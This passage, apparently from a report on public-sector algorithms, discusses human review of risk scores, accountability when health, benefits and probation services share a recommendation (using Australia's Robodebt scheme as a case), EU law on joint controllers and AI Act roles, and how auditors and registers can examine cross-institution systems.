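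Before a partnership starts using a system, analysts could put deliberate errors into some old case records and see how often officers reject the resulting scores. Half the officers would work alone and half could consult a clinician. If consulting a clinician made a difference as large as the one in the Allegheny figures for low scores (60 percent against 30), about 40 errors in each group would give the test a four-in-five chance of detecting it. A test of that size would take a small team a few days, but detecting a smaller difference would require many more cases.

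### The argument against relying on reviewers

Green argues that governments should stop treating human reviewers as the main safeguard. He examined 41 laws, policies and other official documents. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen require that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". In his view, all of them depend on people being able to correct algorithms, which people mostly cannot do. He cites experiments in which people discounted accurate advice and relied on inaccurate advice, and a London trial in which police officers judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were.

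If reviewers can't remove a tool's errors, requiring a reviewer does harm by making a flawed tool seem safe enough to use. It also shifts blame to the reviewer. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the investigators, though careless, had not chosen it.

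Green finds a similar problem in *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about a risk score in criminal sentencing. The state's Supreme Court allowed such scores because judges could use their discretion, and it upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, so the court needed to ask whether the score was good enough to improve them.

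His alternative has two stages. First, an agency must justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. Some uses would be forbidden. In other cases, the algorithm should have a smaller role the less trustworthy it is or the more the decision depends on judging an individual's circumstances. The agency must also show by experiment that people can oversee the tool and that it improves their decisions. It would run experiments with laypeople first, then practitioners, and continue monitoring after launch. Second, the public or an elected body must approve the agency's report before the tool goes into use. One model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

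Green uses "human oversight" to mean only a person's judgement about a particular output. His proposal is a form of human oversight in the wider sense, which includes monitoring and stopping a system. He doesn't want to remove reviewers and let algorithms decide.

The studies of child protection weaken his claim about what people can do. He acknowledges the Allegheny finding but gives more weight to the opposing evidence, much of it from laboratories. The Colorado trial came later and is harder to dismiss, because it involved real families, the staff who normally make these decisions and a measure of harm from a source outside the agency. Even the Dane County judge did better than the tool would have done alone. A more accurate claim would be that reviewers can correct some errors under good conditions, which many offices don't provide.

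But this answer supports Green's demand for evidence. The Colorado county could not have known that its teams used the score well if researchers had not withheld it from some families at random. Green is right that an agency should have to show that its reviewers are effective. His order of testing may be too strict, though, because people may decide differently about invented families in a laboratory than about real ones. An elected body could reasonably approve a short randomised trial as the test and set a date for the tool to stop unless the results justify keeping it.

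The rest of his argument doesn't depend on how good reviewers are. A sheriff's list of schoolchildren who might become criminals would be objectionable even if deputies caught every error in it, and careful review might make the list harder to oppose. Evidence that a tool reduces injuries is a strong reason to use it, but it can't settle whether a county should score families at all. That decision does belong with people the public can remove from office, though they can also make mistakes. A council may approve a tool that burdens a minority with few votes, and New Zealand's minister stopped a study she had misunderstood.

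Green describes one public body approving one agency's plan, but a council, a health service and a probation service may answer to three different bodies. If each body approves only its own agency's part, nobody will have approved the combination, which is what The Hague court objected to in SyRI. The partners would need to submit one joint report, with evidence about reviewers in every institution that acts on the scores, to a body with authority over all of them. Where no such body exists, each partner should at least have to approve the whole plan, and any of them should be able to refuse.

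## Who is accountable when several institutions share a recommendation

When partners jointly approve a shared system, they establish who authorised it but not who is accountable if it harms someone. Each institution can usually point to another that contributed. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long it can take to get answers, even when the calculation is simple division.

### What accountability requires

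*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, which may be a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and it must be possible for the actor to face consequences, though they don't have to follow every time. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or a superior. The consequences range from a fine to a ruined reputation, and a body other than the forum may impose them, as when an ombudsman reports to a parliament that can put pressure on a minister.

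Accountability in this sense differs from transparency, responsibility and liability, which people often confuse with it. A health service that publishes its model's error rates provides *transparency*, but it is accountable only if someone in particular can demand an explanation of those rates and act if the explanation is poor. *Responsibility* can mean causing something, having a duty or deserving blame. A probation officer who approves a score without reading it is responsible for a careless decision even if nobody asks her about it. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty, and a government can pay compensation without explaining anything.

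Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control, such as giving orders in advance, and from consulting people before a decision. Accountability comes after the decision, although officials who expect awkward questions often change their plans beforehand. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) puts more emphasis on this forward-looking side of accountability. It adopts a proposal by Cobbe and colleagues that institutions record relevant information at every stage, from choosing the problem onwards, so that a forum can later review the whole process and not only the software.

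### Five links in one chain

Suppose two patients have the same name and almost the same date of birth.

1. A hospital, the data supplier, enters one of the dates wrongly.
2. A private vendor's matching software merges the two men's records.
3. The regional health service, as issuing institution, has allowed loose matching because strict matching missed too many people. It reports one of the men as at high risk of a mental health crisis, although the crises in the file were the other man's.
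4. The benefits office, an acting institution, requires people with high scores to attend a medical assessment or lose their payments. It sends the invitation to the other man's address.
5. A reviewer sees that the man did not attend, and approves the suspension.

A probation officer then sees the same score, notices that the man has lost his income, and makes him report weekly instead of monthly.

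If any one of the five had acted differently, he would have kept his benefit. Each of them therefore caused the harm, but this gives no way of dividing the blame between them. Dennis Thompson described this in 1980 as the *problem of many hands*. Bovens adds that officials often leave before anyone notices that their ideas worked badly, so an organisation's conduct can result from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

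Computers make the problem worse. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability in computing: many hands, treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and companies owning software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits all four for machine learning. The vendor in the example could call the wrong match a known limitation and point to a contract that excludes damages.

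Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argued in 2023 that the many hands now often belong to separate organisations, linked by flows of data in an *algorithmic supply chain*. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) draws on their work but notes that researchers have documented few of the actual relationships in such chains. Each organisation may know little about the chain beyond its immediate neighbours. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk may not reach the user. A supplier may keep the knowledge confidential, the supplier may not know that it created the risk, or the risk may appear only when several organisations' work is combined. The vendor might have tested its matching software carefully without knowing that a wrong match could stop someone's income.

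The reviewer is the easiest person to blame, because her name is on the decision. Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those who chose it. The benefits reviewer could perhaps have phoned the man, but she could not see that his file contained another person's crises.

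Even a determined forum would have trouble questioning the whole chain, because the hospital's doctors answer to a medical regulator, the benefits office to a minister, and probation partly to a court. Bovens calls this the *problem of many eyes*. Each forum asks for different information and applies its own standards, and in the example each might find its own institution's conduct reasonable.

### Robodebt

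The Department of Human Services ran Robodebt, the scheme mentioned earlier that matched tax-office and welfare records, while the Department of Social Services was in charge of the policy. Robodebt followed fixed rules, with no learned model or joint objective, so it is evidence about shared data and automation but not about optimisers.

Human Services had compared tax and benefit records for years, but its staff had checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand, contacting recipients and, if necessary, employers. The new plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, about 14 times as many a year, with as little staff work as possible. These figures come from the Royal Commission's overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces.

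The software spread the income an employer had reported evenly over the period the employer had given, which could be a whole financial year. By law, however, benefits depended on what a person actually earned each fortnight.

In an invented example, a woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year, truthfully reporting no income. The tax office correctly records her income for the year as 26,000 dollars, but the software averages this to 1,000 dollars a fortnight, including the fortnights when she earned nothing. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above 100 dollars a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of 450 dollars a fortnight, or 5,850 dollars in all, although she owes nothing. The scheme also charged a 10 percent penalty, which would bring the total to 6,435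 dollars.

Under Robodebt she would have had to prove it, possibly with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. If she hadn't replied, the software would have applied the average. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 percent of people made contact. Many former recipients had moved, and staff had deliberately left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters.

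#### Who knew, and what they told others

In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services warned that averaging might not comply with the law, and policy staff warned that debts calculated this way might be wrong. LSJ, a lawyers' magazine, reports that the Royal Commission found no evidence that this advice reached Human Services at the time. But Human Services knew the main point by February 2015, when it told ministers in a briefing that Social Services thought the law would have to change. The social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed the briefing on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes.

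By 3 March the draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary and did not mention averaging. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have thought the scheme no longer needed a change in the law.

Public criticism led the Commonwealth Ombudsman to investigate in early 2017 and to ask Social Services for its legal advice. According to the Royal Commission's confidential chapter, as summarised in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department sent the 2014 advice together with a new advice that the Royal Commission considered incorrect. The department explained that the proposal had changed in between, which the Royal Commission considered false. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully.

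The Ombudsman's office shares some of the blame. According to The Canberra Times, the Royal Commission found that the acting Ombudsman took none of the possible steps to have the legal question resolved, and that his report did more harm than good because it helped the scheme's defenders deflect criticism. Australia formally had every element of accountability in Bovens's definition, including a forum that asked the right question, but the forum received a misleading explanation and did not press hard enough. The scheme continued until shortly after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful.

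#### What the government repaid

The government cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and promised to return the money it had collected. The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023) puts the amount wrongly recovered at more than 750 million Australian dollars from 381,000 people, or nearly 2,000 dollars each. TRT World's *Australia to probe scheme that ripped $1.2B from welfare recipients* gives about 1.2 billion, probably in US dollars. This figure seems to cover all the debts the scheme raised, paid or unpaid, against 433,000 people. A federal court approved a settlement in 2021. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further 475 million Australian dollars in compensation, subject to court approval.

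The people affected received money well before they received explanations. Morrison, who was prime minister when the scheme ended, apologised in parliament for the distress it had caused but did not admit legal liability. The next government set up the Royal Commission in 2022. The commission's July 2023 report, as quoted in Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

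#### What happened to the people involved

The Royal Commission also wrote a sealed chapter about individuals. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, parts of the chapter would go to several bodies, including the Public Service Commissioner, the National Anti-Corruption Commission and a law society.

The Public Service Commissioner found 97 breaches of the code of conduct by 12 people, according to the Australian Council of Social Service. Two former department heads accounted for 25 of the breaches. Both had left the public service, so the Commissioner could not sanction them, only require them to declare the findings if they applied for government work again.

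The National Anti-Corruption Commission took longer. In April 2024 it decided not to investigate any of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. An inspector then found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a deputy began an investigation in April 2025. The results came out in March 2026, eleven years after the Cabinet committee's approval.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Mark Withnell of Human Services by intentionally misleading Social Services staff during work on the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson of Social Services by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four, including Morrison and the former department head Kathryn Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. These are findings on the balance of probabilities, not convictions.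 The Commission did not refer either official for prosecution because the admissible evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, and criminal courts cannot use key admissions from the investigation. ACOSS (2026) expected the outcome to devastate victims.

Both findings concern what an official told another institution, and neither was that averaging itself is corrupt. It is reasonable to blame individuals for such statements, because no forum can work if officials give it false information. The case also suggests that an inquiry may get fuller explanations by using methods that make punishment harder.

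Some recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would make it harder for one institution to keep knowledge from another. The Royal Commission recommended that the two departments share legal advice wherever their work overlaps, and that proposals sent to other agencies or Cabinet ministers include any advice on whether the law must change. It also recommended that officials have a legal duty to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman, and that the Public Service Commissioner be able to investigate former agency heads. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on responses to the Ombudsman.

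### How European law divides the duties

Under Article 26 of the GDPR, institutions that jointly decide why and how to process personal data are *joint controllers*. They must agree who carries out which duties and make the essence of that agreement available to the people whose data they process. They may name a contact point, but a person can exercise their rights against any of the institutions, regardless of the agreement. When several controllers are responsible for harm from the same unlawful processing, Article 82 lets a person claim full compensation from any of them. That controller can then recover the others' shares.

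If the health service, the benefits office and the probation service designed the score together, they are probably joint controllers. The man could then bring his claim without first finding out who merged the records. If the benefits office only started receiving the finished score later, it may be a separate controller, and he would find it harder to work out whose processing went wrong. The vendor is usually a *processor*, which handles data on a controller's instructions and has narrower duties. If the separate directive on criminal justice data covers probation, each country can decide whether people may exercise their rights against every joint controller.

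The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. A *provider* develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system under its own authority. Besides the human oversight duties already described, the provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, check the quality of training data, document the system, make logging possible and correct faults. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system's operation and report serious incidents. It must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. Many public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system.

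In the example, the health service would be the provider if it had commissioned the model under its own name, and the benefits office would be a deployer. The hospital only sends in records, so it is neither, even though its typing error started the chain of events.

The roles can also change. Suppose the health service built the score to offer patients more care, a use that was not high-risk, and the benefits office then used it to decide who keeps a payment. Article 25 may make the benefits office the provider, with all the duties that brings. This would be a good result, because the benefits office used a sign of need as a reason to stop someone's money. But those duties don't apply to uses like this one until December 2027, and regulators enforce them. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, so the man would still depend mainly on the GDPR and national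 law for compensation.

### Three rules, one patient

Neither law specifies who should answer for everything that happened to the man. A partnership could adopt one of three rules.

**Each institution is accountable for its own decision.** If a shared score leads a benefits office to stop a man's payment and a probation service to make him report weekly, the office answers for the payment and the service for the reporting. This approach fits existing law best, because each body made its decision under its own powers and an appeal body can usually overturn it. It also encourages institutions to check a score before using it and to refuse one they can't explain.

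But the man has to fight two cases, and neither office can see the health records that contain the mistake. Even if he wins his benefit back, the score would still be wrong. Each office could also argue that it reasonably relied on the health service, or blame the reviewer.

**The issuing institution is accountable.** The health service is accountable for both harms because both came from its score. The SCHUFA ruling partly supports this rule, because it makes a scoring body accountable when others draw strongly on its scores. The rule encourages careful matching and testing, and a single correction can reach every office.

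The health service can't explain why anybody should lose their income for missing one appointment. If it had to answer for that choice, it would reasonably want control over it, and a health body would end up supervising benefits and probation without any legal authority to do so. The offices that made the decisions would also have less reason to be careful.

**All partners are jointly accountable, and one named official represents them.** The man complains once, and the official has to find out what happened, explain it to him and get every partner to correct its records. This rule deals best with an error that no partner could have found alone, and it encourages the partners to keep a shared log.

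It can also leave everyone with too little reason to prevent the error. Suppose stricter matching would cost the health service 40,000 a year and prevent 100,000 of harm. A phone call before each suspension would cost the benefits office 15,000 and prevent another 30,000 of harm from its own mistakes. Each institution pays for a precaution only if the precaution costs less than the compensation it would otherwise owe.

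| Rule | Stricter matching (costs the health service 40,000) | Phone calls (cost the benefits office 15,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Acting institution answers | No: the health service would owe nothing | Yes: the benefits office would owe 30,000 |
| Issuing institution answers | Yes: the health service would owe 100,000 | No: the benefits office would owe nothing |
| All three share equally | No: the health service would owe about 33,000 | No: the benefits office would owe 10,000 |
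| All three share, and the official can order precautions | Yes | Yes |

Equal shares alone give the worst result, because neither institution takes a precaution that is clearly worth its cost. With authority over the partners, the official would order both and save them 75,000 a year. Public bodies don't respond to money in quite this way, since taxpayers pay the compensation, but the same reasoning applies to managers' time and reputations. Under the acting-institution rule, the benefits and probation services could also offer to pay for stricter matching if they knew that matching was the problem, but in a supply chain they often won't know this.

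The joint rule therefore works only if the official can order corrections, suspend the score in every institution and see the records needed to explain it. Without those powers, the official becomes another moral crumple zone. The official also needs a forum that can question all the partners. If each minister can question only their own institution, the official could give three ministers accounts that are true but incomplete.

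Whoever explains a shared recommendation on behalf of all the institutions should not take all the punishment for it. Bovens finds it practical to start with the organisation or its most senior official, but considers individual accountability fairer when a forum imposes penalties, because it judges people by what they actually did. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* similarly proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. By that test, the health service, which knowingly accepted loose matching, would bear more responsibility than the hospital clerk who mistyped a date, and the benefits office would still answer for treating silence as a reason to stop a payment.

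The best arrangement would probably let the man take his complaint to one official with real powers, keep each acting institution answerable for its own legal decision, and leave the partners to settle the costs among themselves afterwards. Nobody seems to have tested this in a partnership across health, benefits and probation, and it would be expensive for a small one. If the partners can't afford it, they could share less, for example by using the score only to offer help.

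### Whether people can answer for everything

All three rules assume that people and institutions can answer for what software does. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that only they can. Public bodies keep officials to their duties partly through rewards and penalties, which work because people have a lasting dislike of losing money, status or freedom. A developer can make software respond to penalties, but an operator or attacker can remove that response at any time, so punishing the software would not be a reliable deterrent.

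They warn of *ethics sinks*, arrangements in which responsibility disappears because people wrongly assign it to a machine. They say these arrangements result from design decisions, so institutions can avoid them. An institution should keep clear and fair lines of human accountability, make sure the people who work with a system can verify that it works, and use AI only where it doesn't weaken the institution's legitimacy or long-term stability.

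Others disagree. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*, because nobody can predict or control their behaviour well enough to deserve blame for it. In the same year, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders suggested that software could be accountable without being responsible, and could be penalised by modification, disconnection or deletion. Schmitz and Bryson reply that these are maintenance measures and compare them to swatting a fly. Mark Coeckelbergh holds that an entity's moral status depends on how people treat it. Schmitz and Bryson object that a company could then win moral status for a product through design and advertising.

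Their reply to Floridi and Sanders is convincing where the aim is accountability in Bovens's sense. Deleting the matching software might protect the next patient, but it would not give this one an explanation. The responsibility gap is harder to dismiss, because people can be accountable for every decision even if nobody deserves blame for some errors. If the records had merged through a fault that no reasonable test could find, punishing the official would be unfair. She could still owe the man an explanation, and the partnership could still owe him his missing payments and a corrected file.

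The demand for verification is also hard to meet. Schmitz and Bryson give the example of software that highlights disputed points in two documents, which a person can check by reading both documents. A benefits reviewer can't check a risk score this way without the records behind it, so the partners would have to organise verification between them.

Schmitz and Bryson describe a traditional bargain in which officials accept limits on their discretion and, in return, carry little personal blame if they follow the rules. They note that digital systems tend to move discretion from many front-line officials to a few designers and analysts. If front-line staff still take the blame, they unfairly lose the protection the bargain gave them. Those who exercise the discretion should be accountable for it, so the people who chose the matching rule should have to explain it themselves. If they work for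 a vendor, the contract has to require them to appear before the same forum as the officials.

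## Who can audit recommendations that cross institutions

Officials and vendors who must appear before the same forum may still explain poorly what went wrong, because none of them may know. In the example of the two patients, the benefits office and the probation service both acted on a file that contained another man's crises, and neither could have discovered this from its own records. To find the error, somebody would have had to compare the merged file with the hospital's originals.

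An *audit* is an examination against stated criteria by someone who did not build or run the system. Many bodies can audit one institution, and some can audit several of the same kind. It is much harder to find a body that could follow a recommendation from a hospital's records to a benefits office and a probation service, and then report what all three did to the same person.

### Audits, evaluations, reviews and inspections

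People often call any outside look at a system an audit. Suppose the partnership behind the crisis score lets four people examine it.

- An *evaluator* wants to know what difference the score makes. She might withhold it from a random half of cases, as the Colorado researchers did, and compare what happens in each half.
- An *ethical reviewer* reads the plan, usually before launch, and judges whether the partnership ought to carry it out.
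- An *inspector* visits a probation office, reads a sample of files, talks to staff and judges how good the service is. The score is only one of the things she looks at.
- An *auditor* starts from criteria that somebody has already fixed, such as "no more than one match in a thousand joins two different people", and tests whether the partnership meets them. To be 95 percent confident about that one, she would have to check about 3,000 random matches and find no errors.

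The four can reach different verdicts, and a score might pass every audit without helping anyone. A score that prevents crises might still fail an audit because the partnership had no legal basis for using housing records.

An audit is therefore only as good as its criteria. If the only criterion is that the partners have signed a data-sharing agreement, an auditor must pass even a system that merges different people's files. The partners shouldn't write the criteria alone, since they could choose ones they already meet. The law, a published standard or the body that approved the system would be a better source.

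### What an auditor of the whole needs

Auditing one office is mostly a matter of getting into its files. An auditor of a cross-institution system needs more than that.

1. *The objective.* The partners have to disclose what the system is built to raise or lower, the event it predicts, the weights, the threshold and who chose each of them. Otherwise the auditor can check only whether the software followed its instructions.
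2. *Linked outcomes.* She has to find out what later happened to the same people at every institution, including people whom the system never flagged.
3. *Logs of recommendations and overrides.* For each case, the logs should record which score the reviewer saw, which version of the model produced it, what she decided and why. Researchers needed records like these to study the faulty scores in Allegheny County.
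4. *Power over every participant.* If the vendor can refuse to explain its matching rule, the auditor may find that a file is wrong without finding out how many others are.
5. *Independence.* The people under audit should not appoint the auditor, control her budget or decide whether she may publish.
6. *A way to stop the system.* Someone must be able to suspend the score in every institution if the findings are bad enough. Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, a model for checking welfare applications, after a pilot, which was possible partly because one city controlled it.

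The auditor does not have to be the person who stops the system. If she orders a redesign, she will later have to judge it, which damages her independence. The partners would probably do better to agree in advance which findings lead to a suspension and have another body enforce that agreement.

Linked outcomes are harder to audit, because an auditor who collects everyone's health, benefit and probation records creates the data bank that keeping those records separate is meant to prevent. For many questions, she can instead ask each institution how many people from each group reached it and how many it accepted, without collecting names. But she could not tell from these counts that the same mistake caused one man to lose his benefit and have to report weekly to probation. To find cases like his, she could link a random sample of coded records in a secure setting and delete the links afterwards.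 A sample of 500 might be enough to find a common problem, but would probably miss a rare one.

### How three fair-looking stages produce an unfair result

Counts alone are enough to find a kind of harm that separate audits miss. Suppose 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B need supported housing. The health service refers people with high enough scores, the council decides which of them are eligible, and a housing provider chooses whom to accept. At each stage, 80 percent of the remaining people in group A get through, but only 68 percent of those in group B.

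Each institution's auditor applies the *four-fifths rule*, a rough test that American employment regulators have used since 1978. Under this rule, a selection process raises concern if one group's success rate is below 80 percent of the most successful group's. Here, group B's rate is 85 percent of group A's (68 divided by 80), so every institution passes.

| | Group A | Group B | B's rate as a share of A's, this stage | B's rate as a share of A's, from the start |
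|---|---|---|---|---|
| In need | 1,000 | 1,000 | | |
| Referred by the health service | 800 | 680 | 85% | 85% |
| Eligible, according to the council | 640 | 462 | 85% | 72% |
| Accepted by the provider | 512 | 314 | 85% | 61% |

Group B's success rate over the whole process is 61 percent of group A's (0.85³ = 0.614), which fails the test. The process already fails the test after two stages. To pass over three equal stages, group B's rate at each stage would have to be about 93 percent of group A's.

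The calculation assumes that a person has to get through all three stages, that each rate covers only the people who reached that stage, and that the institutions all define the groups in the same way. If the three institutions were instead alternative routes to the same flat and made their decisions independently, 99.2 percent of group A and 96.7 percent of group B would get through at least one, and the gap would nearly disappear. An auditor therefore has to know both the institutions' rates and how their decisions connect.

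The gap can also differ between stages. If the health service is stricter with group B, the people it refers from that group may have greater needs than those it refers from group A, and the council might then accept both groups at the same rate. The council would look fair, but its auditor would never see the people whom the health service had wrongly turned away.

Disparities in burdens compound in the same way. If people in group B are 15 percent more likely than people in group A to advance at each of three stages leading to a sanction, they are 52 percent more likely to be sanctioned.

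A figure of 61 percent does not prove discrimination. The example assumes that everyone needs housing equally, but an auditor of a real system would have to compare people with similar needs. The figure also does not show which institutions should change. If one closed its gap completely, group B would still have only 72 percent of group A's chance, so at least two would have to act, although none of them has broken the rule by itself. An auditor can report this, but somebody with authority over all three has to decide which of them should change and how.

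### The bodies that might do it

Several kinds of body already examine public institutions from outside. Their powers differ between countries, so this comparison is only a general guide.

| Body | Mandate | Access | Independence | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National audit office | Public spending and how well government carries out its policies | Strong for the bodies it audits, which may exclude councils, police forces and vendors | High; usually reports to parliament | Mostly publishes findings and recommendations |
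| Data protection authority | Lawful use of personal data | Strong, and covers nearly every sector | High; EU law requires it | Can order changes, ban processing and often impose fines |
| Sector regulator or inspectorate | Quality, safety or legality of one service | Strong within that service | Varies; some are close to ministers | Ratings and improvement orders, sometimes closure |
| Ombudsman | Unfair or incompetent treatment by public bodies | Usually strong, but often begins with a complaint | High; usually reports to parliament | Mostly recommendations |
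| Equality body | Discrimination | Varies widely | Varies | Supports legal cases; some can investigate or issue orders |
| Court | The legal dispute before it | Can order the parties to disclose evidence | Very high | Can strike down a law, stop a practice or award damages |
| Researchers and journalists | Whatever they choose to study | Whatever is public, leaked or given to them | Free of government, but may depend on funders or on access | Publicity |

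Audit offices seem the most promising starting point, because they already work across departments. The UK's National Audit Office, which audits central government, surveyed government bodies in autumn 2023 and reported in March 2024 that they did not yet use AI widely. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario also looked across its government in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), citing transparency, privacy, security and biased outcomes as reasons.

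A similar audit in New South Wales covered ten agencies. According to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*, 13 of the 15 AI projects reviewed had gone through the state's assessment framework, and the other two were older than the framework. Four projects had no assessment of cyber risk, and only one of the ten agencies had considered AI in its procurement and contract documents. Contracts matter to anyone who wants to audit a vendor later, because they often have to include the right to see the vendor's work.

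But an auditor can compare ten agencies' procedures without following one person through three of them. In the housing example, the New South Wales auditor could have found that all three institutions had completed their assessments.

Data protection authorities have the strongest combination of reach and sanctions. They can demand information from a hospital, a council and a vendor, and under the GDPR they can ban the processing. But they mainly check whether the institutions handle personal data lawfully, and three lawful data flows could still produce the 61 percent. An authority could perhaps treat that as a breach of the GDPR's fairness requirement, but it would then be judging who should get a flat, which is outside its expertise.

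Inspectorates know the services much better and can work together. In England, the inspectorates for social care, health, police and probation already carry out joint inspections of how local services protect children. The Ministry of Justice's *A modern youth justice system* (2026) mentions a forthcoming joint inspection of knife crime by the probation and police inspectorates. A joint team could look at all three stages of the housing process if at least one member could examine a model.

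Ombudsmen and courts usually act only when someone complains or sues, and a person who was never referred for housing may not know there is anything to complain about. Ombudsmen and courts also depend on what institutions tell them. Australia's ombudsman received a misleading explanation of Robodebt, and even the court that struck down the SyRI legislation could not check the state's description of the model.

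Equality bodies are the natural auditors of a gap between groups. Article 77 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, see the documents that the Act requires for certain high-risk systems. If the documents do not show whether someone has broken the law, these bodies can ask the *market surveillance authority*, the national regulator that enforces the Act, to organise a technical test.

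This could help a great deal with the model behind the referrals. It helps less with the rest of the process, because the council's eligibility decision and the provider's interviews may not involve AI. The duties for these systems do not apply until December 2027, so an equality body that asks for the documents today may find that nobody has written them yet.

### What auditors have found with different kinds of access

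The Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's national audit office, has probably done the most systematic work. Its 2021 framework for auditing algorithms covers governance, models and data, privacy, IT security and ethics. In 2022 it applied the framework to nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies used for purposes ranging from housing benefit to predicting where crimes would happen. Three met all the basic requirements. The other six had faults including poor control over how the algorithm performed, possible bias and weak protection against unauthorised access. The police, for example, had not checked their crime prediction system for bias.

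In 2024 the same office asked 70 government organisations about their use of AI, and they reported 433 systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and had entered only about 5 percent in the public algorithm register.

These audits show that a public auditor can examine algorithms that outsiders can't see, and can report failures by the police as well as by a benefits office. But the Court of Audit examined each algorithm as used by one organisation, so its audits do not show that anyone can audit a joint system. Dutch data-sharing partnerships are due to face compulsory audits from March 2027, in addition to receiving a committee's advice on lawfulness.

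Outsiders audited the Allegheny tool using data and documents from the county. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), by Marissa Gerchick and colleagues from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, examined design choices that had seemed technical. The score ranks families against each other, so some families will always be in the top group however safe children become. Some variables record whether a person has *ever* appeared in a particular county database, such as the jail's, so a parent can't lower that part of the score by staying out of trouble.

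Gerchick and colleagues argued that these are policy choices, and that the people they affect had little say in them. Their work is a good example of what an auditor can find with access to the objective and the variables. But the county had chosen to cooperate and was free to ignore the results. A less open county would have been harder to study, so the best-documented systems may not be typical.

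In 2022, Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, examined VioGén, the Spanish domestic violence tool. Spain's interior ministry did not give it access to the system, so Eticas worked with a foundation that supports survivors and combined public documents and statistics with interviews with lawyers and women who had been through the process.

Those interviews could reveal things that no log contains, such as what it is like to answer a long list of questions just after reporting an attack, but they could not show how often the tool was wrong. The women were not a random sample, so their experiences may have been worse or better than average. Ideally, an auditor of a cross-institution system would have the Dutch auditors' legal access and also interview affected people, because they are often the only ones who have dealt with every institution involved.

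### Registers and impact assessments

Auditors can't examine a system they don't know exists, so some governments keep *algorithm registers*, public lists of the tools they use and what each one does.

In the UK, all government departments and their arm's-length bodies have had to comply with the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard since February 2024, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). The standard specifies what they must publish about their algorithms. Compliance is voluntary for local councils and police forces. This is a large gap for cross-institution systems, since councils run most of the British examples described so far.

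New York State's AI inventory has similar gaps, again in services that deal with families. Route Fifty's *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) reports that the inventory leaves out the Office of Children and Family Services, although the office has publicised a subcontractor's use of AI to monitor and train its caseworkers. It also leaves out chatbots in at least seven county social services departments.

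The totals can mislead too. The US government's 2025 inventory lists about 3,600 uses of AI, nearly 70 percent more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. But part of the rise came from NASA, which went from 18 uses to 425 and attributed this mainly to a change in reporting. The inventory leaves out the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community, and agencies differ a lot in how many of their uses they label "high-impact", which triggers minimum safeguards. New Zealand's government survey, on Digital.govt.nz, found 167 uses in operation, three times as many as in its previous count, with the social, justice and health sectors among those reporting the most. It is also hard to tell how much of that increase came from better reporting.

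Registers are more useful when outsiders can track changes to them. Australian federal agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*, a tracker run by ANU Cybernetics at the Australian National University, collects the statements every day and records each edit. If an agency deleted a promise of human review, somebody could notice the next day. The tracker shows that 112 of 126 agencies have published a statement, 11 are exempt and 3 have yet to publish one. It has recorded 436 changes since November 2025.

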